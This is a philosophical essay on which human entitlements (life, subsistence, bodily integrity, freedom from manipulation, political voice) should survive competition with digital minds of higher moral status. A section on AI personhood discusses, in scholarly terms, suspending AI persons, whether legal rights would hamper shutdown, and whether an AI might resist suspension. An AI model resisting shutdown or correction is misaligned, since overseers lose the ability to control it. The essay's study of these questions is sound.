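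These exceptions wouldn't allow a company to cut off the man on the ventilator, because he isn't attacking anyone. But the Committee also gives a more general rule, that intentional killing is permissible only if strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat. This rule doesn't require the person killed to be the source of the threat. If the digital minds would die in a power failure, and their lives counted as life, somebody could try to use the rule to justify cutting him off. The Committee probably didn't mean to allow this, since it also requires killings not to be unjust or disproportionate. Still, a floor for humans should explicitly forbid killing a bystander to save others, because superior numbers or status would affect judgments of proportionality.

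### The kidnapping case that tested the ban on torture

The ban on torture and ill-treatment has no exceptions, and *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010) shows how demanding it can be. In September 2002 Magnus Gäfgen kidnapped a boy in Frankfurt and killed him. The police arrested Gäfgen three days later, believing the boy might still be alive. On the orders of the city's deputy police chief, an officer told Gäfgen that he would suffer intolerable pain if he didn't reveal where the boy was. A specially trained officer was already on the way by helicopter to inflict it. After about ten minutes Gäfgen told them where he had hidden the body.

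The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the officers were trying to save a child, but ruled that the threat was inhuman treatment, which Article 3 of the European Convention forbids. Strasbourg Observers (2020), a blog about the Court, quotes its reasoning that because the ban is absolute, "there can be no weighing of other interests" against it. Some judges dissented on other points but agreed with the majority on this one, as shown in their opinion, reproduced in the legal database Lexploria.

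On this reasoning, it wouldn't have mattered if Gäfgen had hidden a thousand children, or a being of higher moral status, because the Court did not weigh what the kidnapped child stood to lose.

The Court still has to judge whether treatment was severe enough for the ban to cover it, which depends on how long it lasted, how it affected the victim and other circumstances. It decided that the threat to Gäfgen was inhuman treatment but not cruel enough to be torture. Treatment slightly below the minimum severity isn't covered at all, so McMahan's complaint about trivial differences applies here. But the Court mostly looks at what happened to the victim, and a larger benefit to someone else doesn't make the victim's pain less severe.

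Despite the ban, the German judges admitted physical evidence that the police found as a result of threatening Gäfgen. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Threat of Torture during Interrogation Amounts to Inhuman Treatment* explains that the Court still found his trial fair because the judges had excluded the confessions he made under threat. The two officers were guilty of a crime under German law, but their only criminal penalty was a suspended fine.

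### Whether the lists would protect humans from other minds

In *Aksoy v. Turkey* (1996), as in *Gäfgen*, the European Court upheld the ban despite strong pressure. It accepted that terrorism in south-east Turkey was a public emergency, but still found that the police had tortured a detainee. The judges had to decide what the police did to him, without considering whether it was justified. A list of rights is easier to defend when it is short and specific enough for courts to apply it this way.

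The police had still tortured him. A court can reject a state's excuse, but usually only after the event, and the Committee has several times criticized states for suspending non-derogable rights or having laws that put them at risk. There is better evidence that these rights withstand legal argument than that police respect them in practice.

Human rights treaties also bind states, not the company that supplies the ventilator. The state must protect his life against private persons and entities, which would presumably include digital minds, but the Committee asks only for reasonable measures that don't put a disproportionate burden on the state. So a government that may never kill him arbitrarily may still consider the burden on itself when deciding how much to do to save him. The duty also gives citizens little protection if their government is weaker than whatever threatens them.

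The emergency clauses rest on the assumption that conditions will eventually return to normal, but competition with a large digital population might never end. The Committee insists that derogations be temporary. The European Court of Human Rights has never explicitly required the emergency itself to be temporary, and it accepted one in Northern Ireland that lasted many years.

A government couldn't honestly call a permanent situation an emergency, so it would have to respect all human rights, not only those on the list. But the treaties allow governments to limit many rights in normal times to protect the rights of others. The American Convention, for example, allows limits on movement, assembly and association for this purpose, and allows the law to subordinate a person's use of property to the interest of society. If digital minds counted as "others" and as part of society, governments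 could use these ordinary limits to take a great deal from humans without suspending any right.

The American Convention on Human Rights defines a person as "every human being", so digital minds currently can't claim rights under it. But this definition protects humans only by excluding their competitors. It gives no reason for humans to keep their rights once the law recognizes other persons, and a digital majority could change it. The rule against discriminatory emergency measures doesn't mention species, so a government that suspended only the rights of humans might not clearly violate it.

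### When an AI person also has a right to exist

In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) examine what would happen if the law recognized some AI systems as persons. They don't think any current system qualifies and don't recommend building one that would. They reply to critics, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who fear that rights for AI would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system.

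Alexander and Simon assume that an AI person would have a right to "continuity of existence", as fundamental as a human's right to life, that would protect it from permanent deletion. But engineers can suspend a system while saving its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its current state, then restart it later. Alexander and Simon argue that such a suspension doesn't violate the right to exist and only restricts the system's liberty, as quarantine or pretrial detention restricts a human's. Governments may restrict liberty if they follow a fair procedure.

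Courts applying a proportionality test ask whether a less restrictive measure would have been enough, so deleting a dangerous AI person is hard to justify if suspending it would protect humans. Alexander and Simon compare deletion to the death penalty and would hold it to the same standards.

The proposed procedure, mainly for the United States, resembles the law on quarantine and on committing people to psychiatric hospitals. A trusted AI without personhood would watch for signs of danger and could suspend an AI person at once. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case. The suspended system couldn't speak for itself, so an agent it had chosen beforehand would represent it. There would be appeals and regular reviews, at which the government might have to show that no available retraining could make the system safe. Without such reviews, a suspension could quietly become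 permanent, which would amount to deletion.

Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Debatable AI Persons*, is less optimistic about the practical effects. He thinks that even partial legal protection would make it harder to shut off, test and confine systems that may or may not be persons. Reviewing a suspension afterwards, as Alexander and Simon propose, would answer some of this concern, but lawyers could still delay a retraining or force a restart.

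Alexander and Simon also suggest that a system with a guaranteed right to exist would have less reason to resist suspension. A LawAI commentary disputes a similar idea. Using a formal model of conflict between humans and AI, it finds that basic rights alone, such as a right not to be turned off, can't reliably make humans safer.

The distinction between suspension and deletion could protect humans substantially, because it doesn't depend on who has the higher moral status. A court required to choose the less destructive measure should pause digital minds, which can be restarted, rather than turn off a man's ventilator, even if each of those minds matters more than he does.

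Other parts of the argument are more dangerous for humans. Alexander and Simon allow that a court could override an AI person's right to exist, not only its liberty, if human safety required it and the procedure was fair. The same reasoning would seem to let a court override a human's right to life for the safety of AI persons, who might be far more numerous. They do say that humans would keep an "absolute right" to protection by their states against harm from AI, but the right the Human Rights Committee describes is weaker and requires only reasonable measures.

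Their suggestion that humans might qualify for extra protection as a vulnerable class is more promising. Courts already give some groups special consideration because they are easily harmed, and superior minds could easily harm humans whatever the relative moral status of the two.

A suspended system may also lose future opportunities, although Alexander and Simon say it gives up none. A very fast mind could miss centuries of experience during a one-year pause. It might get the time back later, but its friends and projects might be gone by then.

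Alexander and Simon are mostly concerned with systems that threaten people. The digital minds competing with the man on the ventilator have done nothing dangerous and only need the same electricity. Quarantine and detention are poor precedents for pausing these minds, since a government doesn't lock up healthy, innocent people because somebody else needs their food. The case for pausing them has to be that the man would lose more than they would, which is less clear if the shortage lasts.

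## Tests for choosing what belongs in the floor

The treaty lists don't follow one principle, so they can't show whether a new candidate, such as freedom from manipulation, belongs in the floor with the ban on torture. Three philosophers offer tests that could. Henry Shue looks for rights that people need to enjoy any other right. Martha Nussbaum looks for abilities without which a life falls short of human dignity. James Griffin looks for whatever a person needs to choose a life and pursue it.

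### Rights that every other right depends on

Henry Shue, in *Basic Rights* (1980), calls a right basic if nobody can enjoy any other right without it. A girl doesn't enjoy a right to go to school if anyone may beat her on the way there, whereas someone who never went to school can still be safe. Safety from assault is therefore basic and education isn't, even though education may enrich a life more. A society that can't guarantee both should guarantee safety first.

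Tomalty explains in *The Link between Subsistence and Human Rights* that, for Shue, people enjoy a right only if social institutions give them a reasonable guarantee against "standard threats", which Shue defines as "common, or ordinary, and serious but remediable". These include muggers but not meteorites. A man whom anyone could easily attack therefore does not enjoy a right against assault, even if nobody has attacked him so far.

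The test is whether people could still enjoy each of their other rights if a society stopped guaranteeing the candidate right. Without physical security, thugs can keep voters away from the polls, break up religious services and frighten witnesses out of court. They can block any other right in the same way, so security is basic.

Shue's list contains physical security, subsistence and some liberties, mainly freedom of movement and participation in the decisions that control everyone's security and subsistence. Nickel's *Poverty and Rights* quotes Shue's definition of subsistence, which covers unpolluted air and water, adequate food, clothing and shelter, and minimal preventive health care.

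Shue includes participation among the basic rights because people without it can have food but no right to it. A kindly dictator could keep everyone safe and fed, but he could stop feeding them tomorrow, and they would have no way to make him start again. In his notes Shue calls the enjoyment of basic rights "an all-or-nothing matter", because each depends on all the others. On this view, a human population that was safe and well fed for centuries without ever voting would have been lucky rather than protected by a floor.

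Each basic right imposes three kinds of duty: to avoid depriving people of what the right protects, to protect them from others who would deprive them, and to aid those who have been deprived. In the ventilator case, the power company must not cut the man off, the state must stop the company from doing so, and if both fail, someone must bring him a generator. Shue rejects the common contrast between cheap rights against interference and expensive rights to assistance, because even a right against assault requires police and courts.

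### Whether a starving person can be safe from torture

The main objection to Shue is that rights don't depend on each other this tightly. One of his arguments for including subsistence is that hungry people are too weak to use their rights. This is true of freedom of assembly, but Simon Caney points out that people don't need strength to be free from assault or equal before the law.

Shue's better argument is that hungry people are easy to coerce. Someone with no other way to get food might agree to limited, non-fatal torture in exchange for a meal, so they aren't secure even against torture. Mark Wicclair objected that the state could outlaw such bargains and enforce the ban. People would then be starving but safe from torture, so their right against torture would not depend on a right to food. Tomalty notes that Thomas Pogge makes a similar point, and *What Does It Mean To Enjoy Something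 As a Right?* (Yonehara 2021) places him among the critics who deny that any right is basic in Shue's sense.

Elizabeth Ashford defends a modified version of Shue's argument. She accepts that a state could protect starving people from torture by banning bargains in which they submit to it for food, but the ban would make them worse off, since they would accept the torture only because starving is worse. Similarly, when a government bans child labor and does nothing else, some children go hungry because their families needed the wages. Ashford argues that protecting a right shouldn't damage the holder's most fundamental interests, so the only acceptable way to remove the threat is to ensure that nobody is desperate enough to take the bargain.

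Tomalty finds Ashford's argument persuasive but doubts that it establishes a moral right that each human holds against everyone else. She relies on Onora O'Neill's objection that everyone can refrain from torturing others, but nobody can feed all the world's hungry people. So until an institution assigns that task, a hungry person can't identify who has wronged them. Tomalty concludes that the argument supports a legal right to subsistence, which people hold against their own state. A legal right may be enough for a floor, provided that somebody decides in advance who has to supply what.

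Digital minds could make the torture bargain more realistic. A company might offer free food to people who let its system adjust what they want. A government that banned the offer would leave those people hungry, while one that allowed it would let the company trade food for control over their desires. Ashford's argument applies here too, so a society that wants to protect people from manipulation has a strong reason to feed them.

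James Nickel (2021), in *Linkage Arguments For and Against Rights*, distinguishes between support that is indispensable to a right and support that is merely very useful. Shue claims only that people need subsistence for the full realization of their other rights. Nickel replies that many people who accept a right to vote would settle for a medium level of realization if they thought about the cost. A country with some hungry citizens can hold tolerable elections, so ending hunger would help its democracy but isn't indispensable to it.

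Pablo Gilabert would count rights as indivisible if they are highly useful to each other. Nickel, in *Indivisibility and Linkage Arguments*, rejects this and reserves the word for rights that are indispensable to each other. The difference matters for a floor because, if Shue's basic rights are indispensable to each other, humans who give up one lose all of them. If the rights are only useful to each other, those humans hold the rest less securely, which they might accept in exchange for something valuable enough.

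Shue's method could also let in too many rights, since almost any right has many useful conditions, such as good roads for the right to vote. Nickel answers that governments can provide many of these conditions without making them rights, and that a stronger reason can outweigh even a very strong reason to recognize a right. That is sensible advice for drafting a constitution, but it would not give humans an untradeable entitlement, because the needs of a billion digital minds might be the stronger reason.

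Shue's claim is strongest in extreme cases. A country can hold elections while some of its people are hungry, but a person who starves to death cannot vote or enjoy any other right. So his test strongly supports guaranteeing enough food to live on, and gives weaker support to the rest of what he includes in subsistence.

### Ten capabilities

Nussbaum starts from what people are actually able to do and be, which she calls their capabilities. Her procedure, in books including *Women and Human Development* (2000) and *Creating Capabilities* (2011), is to imagine a life that lacks some capability and ask whether it would still be worthy of human dignity. She arrives at ten:

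- Living a life of normal length.
- Bodily health, including adequate food and shelter.
- Bodily integrity, including freedom of movement, safety from assault, and choice in sex and reproduction.
- Using the senses, imagination and thought.
- Having emotions and attachments, without fear ruining them.
- Practical reason, which means forming a view of what is good and planning one's own life.
- Affiliation, or living with others and having their respect.
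- Living with concern for animals, plants and nature.
- Play.
- Control over one's environment, both political (taking part in decisions) and material (holding property and finding work).

Governments owe each person all ten capabilities up to a threshold, which each country sets for itself within limits. They owe people the ability to do these things, whether or not people choose to do them. A fasting monk, for example, may be as thin as a famine victim, but he could have eaten and chose not to.

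Nussbaum rules out two kinds of exchange. A person can't make up for lacking one capability by having more of another, so free speech doesn't compensate for hunger. She also treats every person as an end, so gains to some people don't justify leaving someone else below the threshold. The floor needs this second rule, because only it prevents a person's entitlements from being traded for benefits to others. A superior mind could agree that free speech is no substitute for food and still take a human's food to feed others.

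The usual complaint is that the list of ten capabilities is too long for every item to be exempt from trade-offs. A poor country can't bring everyone up to all ten thresholds at once, and few people would let a patient die to preserve somebody's opportunities for play. The capabilities start to look like goals rather than guarantees if governments may trade one for another, but if such trades are forbidden, a poor government does wrong whatever it chooses.

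Nussbaum accepts that a government forced to choose between entitlements does wrong whichever it chooses. She calls such choices tragic and says the government should work out how to avoid facing the same one again. Her example is poor parents in India who kept their children out of school because they needed the children's wages. Flexible school hours and a free midday meal let these families manage while their children went to school. She also thinks that when governments can't do everything, they should start with capabilities that promote several others, an idea she takes from Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit and one that is close to Shue's view.

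This is a good reply if the scarcity is temporary, as it was for those families. If humans had to compete indefinitely with a large digital population for energy, the government might face tragic choices every day, and humans couldn't rely on a guarantee that it broke every day. Lower thresholds would help because, as Nickel observes, rights compete more for resources when governments realize them fully. But the ten capabilities probably can't all be untradeable at the level Nussbaum has in mind. The best candidates are those that mostly require others to leave people alone, such as bodily integrity, and those with a threshold that takes few resources to meet. Providing a little free time for play takes far fewer resources than providing a full education.

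### What it takes to choose a life

Griffin's *On Human Rights* (2008) derives human rights from the ability to form an idea of a good life and try to live it, which he calls normative agency. A person can do this only if nobody else controls their choices, they have enough education and resources to have real options, and others do not block the path they choose.

Griffin adds what he calls practicalities, facts about people and societies that help turn a vague value into a usable rule. He uses them to settle where to draw the line on bodily security, because agency alone doesn't clearly forbid taking someone's kidney against their will. The person recovers in a few weeks and can then choose and pursue a life as before. A superior mind that wanted human organs for research might prefer a different line, and Griffin's account leaves more room for argument about this than Nussbaum's does.

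His case for subsistence is simpler than Shue's. In a passage that Nickel quotes, he reasons that if human rights protect an autonomous life, they should protect life itself, and therefore also "some minimum material provision". Nickel calls this a shared grounds argument, because it derives two rights from the same value instead of claiming that one depends on the other. Wicclair's objection doesn't affect it, because even if a starving person can be secure from torture, they can't do much to lead the life they would like.

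The most serious objection is that many humans can't choose a life. Newborns can't yet, people with advanced dementia no longer can, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities never will be able to. Griffin accepts that infants have no human rights and that children acquire them in stages. He insists that we still have weighty obligations to all these people, and warns that the word "rights" loses its meaning if it covers everything that matters morally.

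That may be a reasonable view of the word, but it is a poor basis for a floor because it leaves out the people least able to defend themselves. Counting past or future agency would include infants and people with dementia, but not people who never become able to choose. Some philosophers think a person can exercise agency with a helper's support, which would include more of them. It seems better to base only some entitlements, such as political voice, on agency, and to base protection from being killed, hurt or starved on the capacity to suffer.

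Griffin's test may not protect even people who can choose. A mind that plans over centuries might see human adults much as adults see toddlers, and conclude that humans don't really choose their lives either. Griffin can reply that ordinary reflection about how to live is enough, however much better another being is at it. Buchanan defends the same kind of threshold for moral status, so Griffin's reply is open to the same doubt about whether there is a higher one.

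### The tests applied to the six candidates

The table applies each test to the threats its author had in mind, which come from other people, governments and markets.

| Candidate | Shue: do all other rights depend on it? | Nussbaum: does human dignity require it? | Griffin: does choosing and pursuing a life require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Yes. The dead enjoy no rights, and death threats can stop people from using any right. | Yes. A life of normal length is on her list. | Yes, for people who can choose. Nobody can pursue a life they have lost. |
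| Bodily integrity | Yes for assault and torture, which can frighten people out of using any right. A harmless procedure without consent is less clear. | Yes. It is on her list, with safety from assault and reproductive choice. | Mostly. Torture attacks the ability to choose, but losing a kidney may not. |
| Freedom from manipulation | No. Ordinary persuasion seldom stops people from claiming their rights. | Yes. Practical reason requires people to form their own view of what is good. | Yes. People whose desires are under someone else's control aren't choosing for themselves. |
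| Subsistence | Yes, because desperate people will sell their other rights. Nickel would often call it very useful instead. | Yes. Bodily health includes food and shelter. | Yes, but only as much as a person needs to choose and pursue a life. |
| Political voice | Yes. People without it depend on their rulers' goodwill for everything else. | Yes. Control over one's environment includes taking part in political decisions. | It depends on the society. People can plan their own lives without a vote. |
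| Control over human affairs | No. A government shared with other minds could guarantee every right if humans had a real say in it. | Not directly. Her list gives control to individuals, not to humans as a group. | No. Individuals choose lives, and Griffin doubts that groups have human rights. |

All three tests support including life, subsistence and the core of bodily integrity in the floor, but for different reasons, so someone who thinks Wicclair refuted Shue can still accept subsistence on Griffin's grounds. The agreement is not completely independent, however, because all three philosophers wanted to explain or improve human rights as they already knew them, and would have thought a test that left out the right to life was a bad one.

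The main difference between these results and the treaty lists is that the results include subsistence and none of the treaty lists does. The drafters asked what a government can always manage, even in a war, whereas the philosophers asked what people need. Anyone setting a floor for humans has to answer both questions, because a digital population would bear some of the cost of human subsistence and would want to know how large that cost could get.

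The tests give different results for political voice because Griffin and Shue value different things. Griffin cares about each person's control over their own life, and one vote among millions adds very little to that. He concludes that deriving democracy from human rights requires further facts about the society in question. Shue cares about whether people have any security for what they already possess. Votes help provide it even if each one has almost no effect, because rulers who face elections have a reason to keep their promises.

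The floor could include only entitlements that pass every test, which would leave out voice, freedom from manipulation, and control over human affairs. Or it could include any that pass at least one test, which would leave out only control. Neither rule is very good, because some of the failures depend on facts that could change. Freedom from manipulation, for example, fails Shue's test only because persuaders have been fairly weak so far.

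### When the threat is a far more capable mind

Shue's list is a response to police who torture, thugs who intimidate and markets that leave people without food. But his test depends on which threats are common at the time, so it should be applied again when new ones arise.

Manipulation is the clearest example. Nickel points out that people can often waive their legal rights, and that some never use theirs because they don't know about them or think protest is useless. Suppose a digital mind could reliably persuade people to sign away their property, vote as it wished and see nothing wrong with either. Their rights would remain in law, but nobody would claim them. All other rights would then depend on freedom from manipulation, so it would be basic by Shue's test.

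His argument about the kindly dictator also bears on control over human affairs. If humans kept their votes but had no way to make a superior mind respect the result, they would depend on its goodwill as much as the dictator's subjects depend on his. This suggests that humans need some control over the courts, power supplies and armed forces that enforce the guarantee, though they would not need to run everything themselves.

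Ordinary citizens can't overpower their own army, but people don't usually conclude that citizens have no rights. The argument is consistent with this, because governments have always needed soldiers, tax collectors and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A superior mind with machines to do this work might need no human help, in which case a strike or a mutiny would not restrain it.

The problem with Shue's definition is that a standard threat has to be remediable, so people would lose the protection when the danger was greatest. If a mind could manipulate anyone and no institution could stop it, the threat would not be standard, and people could fully enjoy their rights, in Shue's sense, without any guarantee against it.

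There are two ways to repair this. One is to judge whether a threat is remediable while people can still do something about it. A government may be unable to restrain a superior mind that already runs the power grid, but it could have refused to hand over the grid. The other is to treat Shue's three duties separately. The duty to avoid depriving humans of their rights remains, because a superior mind can fulfill it however weak humans are. The duty to protect humans would fall on institutions too weak to carry it out, unless other digital minds helped. The duty to aid them would fall on whoever had the resources, and that might no longer be humans. Much of the floor would then depend on superior minds restraining themselves, which is a good reason to act on threats while people still can.

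Nussbaum's and Griffin's tests are less sensitive to new threats because they begin with what a human life requires rather than what endangers it. Both already include freedom from manipulation, but new threats would change how much protection people need. A secondary education may be enough to resist a human salesman, but someone facing a much better persuader might also need a trustworthy adviser or a waiting period before a contract takes effect.

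The problem with these tests is that other minds can pass them too. Any digital mind that chooses and pursues a life would have rights under Griffin's test too. Nussbaum has extended her approach to animals, giving each kind of creature entitlements suited to its own form of life, and a super-beneficiary's form of life might require a lot of resources. Neither test gives humans priority when there isn't enough for everyone. Shue's doesn't either, since a digital mind can't enjoy any rights without electricity.

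Nickel describes an argument that people could use to settle such conflicts. A right can lose support by interfering with an accepted right, just as it can gain support by helping one. He imagines a defender of free public education who opposes a universal basic income because it would use up the money for schools. Humans could make a similar argument against paying a basic income to digital minds that copy themselves without limit.

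But digital minds could use the same argument against humans. If their right to exist were well accepted, they could object that human subsistence uses energy that would keep far more of them running. Nickel lists excluding some people from a right as one way to trim it, and a digital majority might decide to exclude humans. A human entitlement is less exposed to this argument if it takes little from other minds and the amount is fixed in advance. A ban on killing humans takes very little, and a fixed ration of energy for each human takes a known amount, so long as the human population doesn't grow too fast. A promise to give humans whatever they need to flourish would be much easier to attack.

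## Life: each human being or humanity as a whole

A guarantee of human life could protect each person or only the species. Under an individual guarantee, nobody may kill a human, or leave one to die, for the benefit of other beings. A species guarantee would ensure that there are always humans. People tend not to distinguish the two because the disasters they usually imagine, such as an all-out nuclear war, might violate both.

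Either guarantee can hold without the other. Suppose digital minds want nearly all the world's energy, so they keep a few thousand humans in a comfortable reserve with doctors, schools and plenty of children, and cut off everyone else. The species survives, but billions of people have died for the benefit of others. Now suppose every human alive today has a long, healthy life, but nobody ever has another child. Humanity dies out in a little over a century, even though nobody kills or abandons anyone.

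### How little a species guarantee costs

A species can survive with relatively few individuals. The anthropologist Cameron Smith estimated in 2014 that a starship would need roughly 14,000 to 44,000 people to found a genetically healthy colony. Other researchers have put the number near 100, assuming strict rules about who has children with whom. Forty thousand people would be one in 200,000 of the humans now alive.

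In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the energy that keeps one human alive could run 120 digital minds. A reserve of 40,000 humans would take the place of 4.8 million digital minds, while supporting eight billion humans would take the place of 960 billion. Digital minds could easily support the reserve, so humans could probably get them to agree to it. But a person picked at random would have a 1 in 200,000 chance of a place in it.

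The reserve might also be too small to count as humanity. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, imagines a catastrophe whose few survivors can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. She thinks humanity would be over even though the species still existed, because she defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. A guarantee based on her definition would need a population large enough to sustain a culture. That might be millions of people, still a tiny fraction of the present number.

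Under some other definitions of humanity, the guarantee could hold with no humans left. Finneron-Burns notes that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include digital minds that outlived the last human. She also cites a 2017 paper in which Derek Shiller concluded that humans should engineer their own extinction to free resources for artificial minds with much better lives. Defenders of a species guarantee therefore have to specify that they mean biological humans and explain why biology matters. Finneron-Burns suggests, following Bernard Williams, that it matters to humans because they feel kinship with their own kind, even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the universe. That kinship gives humans a reason to want the guarantee, but a digital mind may not share that reason.

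### Whether humanity matters apart from its members

Billions of people will die whether or not humanity goes extinct. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that the key difference seems to be whether others outlive them, and asks why that matters. One answer is that human survival allows many more happy lives. This argument is dangerous for humans to rely on, because digital minds could supply far more happy lives from the same resources.

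Frick (2017) instead argues in *On the survival of humanity* that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not just because it is useful to someone. He thinks the appropriate response to this value is to sustain humanity. In passages that Finneron-Burns quotes, Frick bases this value on human capacities such as complex language, moral sensitivity, art and a sense of history. He adds that cherishing something doesn't commit anyone to wanting more of it.

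Finneron-Burns objects that this works for the Great Sphinx but not for humanity. People can look after the Sphinx without building another, but humans die, so humanity is more like a forest that lasts only if somebody keeps planting trees. Frick can accept this, because preserving a forest requires some new trees but not as many as possible.

Frick's view is appealing here because it doesn't automatically treat the arrival of something better as a reason to get rid of humans. A librarian who treasures a medieval manuscript won't burn it to make room for a better book. But she might burn it to save someone from freezing to death, and digital minds might need the energy humans use just as badly. So humanity's final value gives digital minds a reason to preserve it, but a serious enough need could outweigh that reason.

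The reason to preserve humanity may also depend on how well humans are doing. Frick wants humanity to survive in a flourishing state. In an abstract posted by Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton makes a related point against the utilitarian view. He argues that a large dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia, yet failing to postpone extinction seems terrible only if the lost future would have been utopian. Guaranteeing only that humanity survives would protect very little of what either philosopher cares about.

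Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) is about what humanity's survival does for people who are already alive. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. In another version, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone becomes infertile and nobody dies early. Scheffler thinks many people would lose interest in much of what they do. A cancer researcher might see little point in a project that would take decades, and even novels and music might seem less worthwhile. If he is right, people depend on the existence of future strangers more than they realize.

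His argument is weaker if digital minds will exist afterwards. They could finish the researcher's project and read the novels, and some people would find that consoling. Others would feel that the wrong beings had inherited everything. How many would feel this way is an empirical question, and the answer affects how much a species guarantee is worth to living people.

*What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), an earlier paper by Finneron-Burns, approaches extinction through contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. She considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatize them psychologically. She accepts only the last two, because contractualist objections have to come from particular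 people on their own behalf, and people who never exist cannot make any.

On this view, the reserve is a terrible wrong because each person left outside it has an overwhelming complaint. A childless last generation may not be wrong if people choose it freely and can bear it. If somebody imposes it on them, the distress Scheffler describes is the kind of complaint a contractualist can recognize.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply to both Frick and Finneron-Burns that merely possible people may have a claim to exist. Such claims would strengthen the case against human extinction if only possible humans had them, but possible digital minds could have them too, and there could be far more of those minds. Humans would not face these competing claims if Finneron-Burns is right that merely possible people have no claim to exist.

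### Hong's argument against replacing humanity

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, shows why it is difficult for someone who cares only about well-being to object to replacing humans with super-beneficiaries. He supposes that the resources for one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times the human's well-being. Under a principle he considers, "beneficent replacement", swapping the human for the ten makes the world better. Anyone who accepts this principle for every swap has to conclude that the best world contains no humans.

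Utilitarians accept the principle because each swap multiplies well-being by 1,000. More surprisingly, prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, accept it too. One way to give this extra weight is to take the square root of each individual's well-being before adding. A human with a well-being of 100 then contributes 10, while ten super-beneficiaries with 10,000 each contribute 1,000 altogether, so the swap is still an improvement, though by a factor of 100 rather than 1,000.

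Hong's solution is to apply the priority to groups instead of individuals. He adds up the well-being of all humans and, separately, of all super-beneficiaries. He then puts each total through a curve that flattens as the total rises, and adds the two results:

overall good = *g*(total human well-being) + *g*(total super-beneficiary well-being)

Because the curve *g* flattens, more well-being for an already very well-off group eventually adds less than keeping some humans. In Hong's example, humans get one unit of well-being from each percent of the world's resources, super-beneficiaries get 1,000, and *g* is the square root. The best division gives humans about 0.1 percent. Working out some other divisions shows how little is at stake:

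| Share for humans | Overall good |
|---|---|
| 0% | 316.23 |
| 0.1% | 316.39 |
| 1% | 315.64 |
| 50% | 230.68 |
| 100% | 10.00 |

Human extinction makes the world worse, but only by about one part in 2,000. Giving humans any share above about 0.4 percent, such as 1 percent, is worse than letting them die out. The best human share also shrinks as super-beneficiaries become more efficient, and it is 0.01 percent if they are 10,000 times as efficient as humans.

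Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise with the same share. They point out that giving digital minds 99.99 percent is almost as good for a utilitarian as giving them everything. It could also be at least 90 percent as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world astronomically richer. The benefit to humans depends on that new wealth arriving. If total wealth were only what now supports eight billion people, 0.1 percent of it would support about eight million.

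If the curve is a logarithm instead of a square root, the best division is half and half, no matter how efficient the super-beneficiaries are, and leaving humans with nothing is infinitely bad. Hong says he used the square root because it is simple. His argument doesn't show which curve is correct, so humans can't tell from it whether they are entitled to half of everything or almost nothing.

The answer also depends on who counts as a group. If every individual is a separate group, Hong's theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to one group, it becomes a standard theory such as utilitarianism. Hong suggests that a group matters when membership helps explain large differences in well-being, which would separate humans from super-beneficiaries. But Shulman and Bostrom note that some digital minds could differ from each other more than a human differs from a cat. If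 digital minds formed ten equally efficient groups, the human share would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 percent with the square root, or from 50 to about 9 percent with the logarithm.

Hong recognizes an awkward result for very large, poor groups. Suppose there are a few fabulously well-off royals and an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. If the population is large enough, its total well-being exceeds that of the royals, so the royals count as the disadvantaged group. It can then be better to create one more royal with an okay life than to double the well-being of everyone in the masses. Hong suggests adding up well-being within a group differently, but he is also willing to accept the result. He reasons that insects outnumber humans, so a theory that always favored the masses might give insects everything.

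This is a useful reply to utilitarians who think humans should make way for better minds. It supports something like a species guarantee, but it gives individuals almost no protection. Hong mainly asks how to divide resources between AI and future humans, so the human population could shrink through fewer births. But the formula contains only group totals, so killing people to reach the ideal total could also count as an improvement.

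### Risking extinction for a longer life

Existing people may have reasons of their own to put the species at risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch an AI that might cure aging but might also kill everyone. He considers only people already alive, and leaves future generations and the moral status of digital minds for later work.

His simplest calculation assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If a successful AI kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. A launch that has a probability *x* of killing everyone still raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so *x* can be as high as 97 percent. If success would extend the average remaining life only to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk is 33 percent.

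Waiting could make the launch safer, but people would die in the meantime. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's basic timing formula gives a wait of about nine years when the risk starts at 50 percent, and about eight months when it starts at 20 percent. In both cases people launch when there is still a 19 percent chance that everyone will die. Someone who wanted to guarantee humanity's survival would wait much longer, even if nobody now alive lived to see the launch.

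The calculation doesn't protect each existing person either. Bostrom notes that the risk can also be read as the expected fraction of people who die. As one critic observed, his formula would then approve of killing 97 percent of humans so that the remaining 3 percent could live 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. The roughly 240 million survivors could easily continue the species, but the other 97 percent would have lost the individual guarantee of life.

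Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal disease. But patients usually decide about their own operations, while a launch would impose the risk on everyone. People also stand to gain different amounts, and Bostrom acknowledges that those who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than those who are healthy and comfortable. A shared gamble still differs from the reserve, because nobody picks out victims in advance and everyone might benefit. An individual guarantee against being sacrificed for others may not forbid such a gamble, which is a good reason to have a species guarantee as well.

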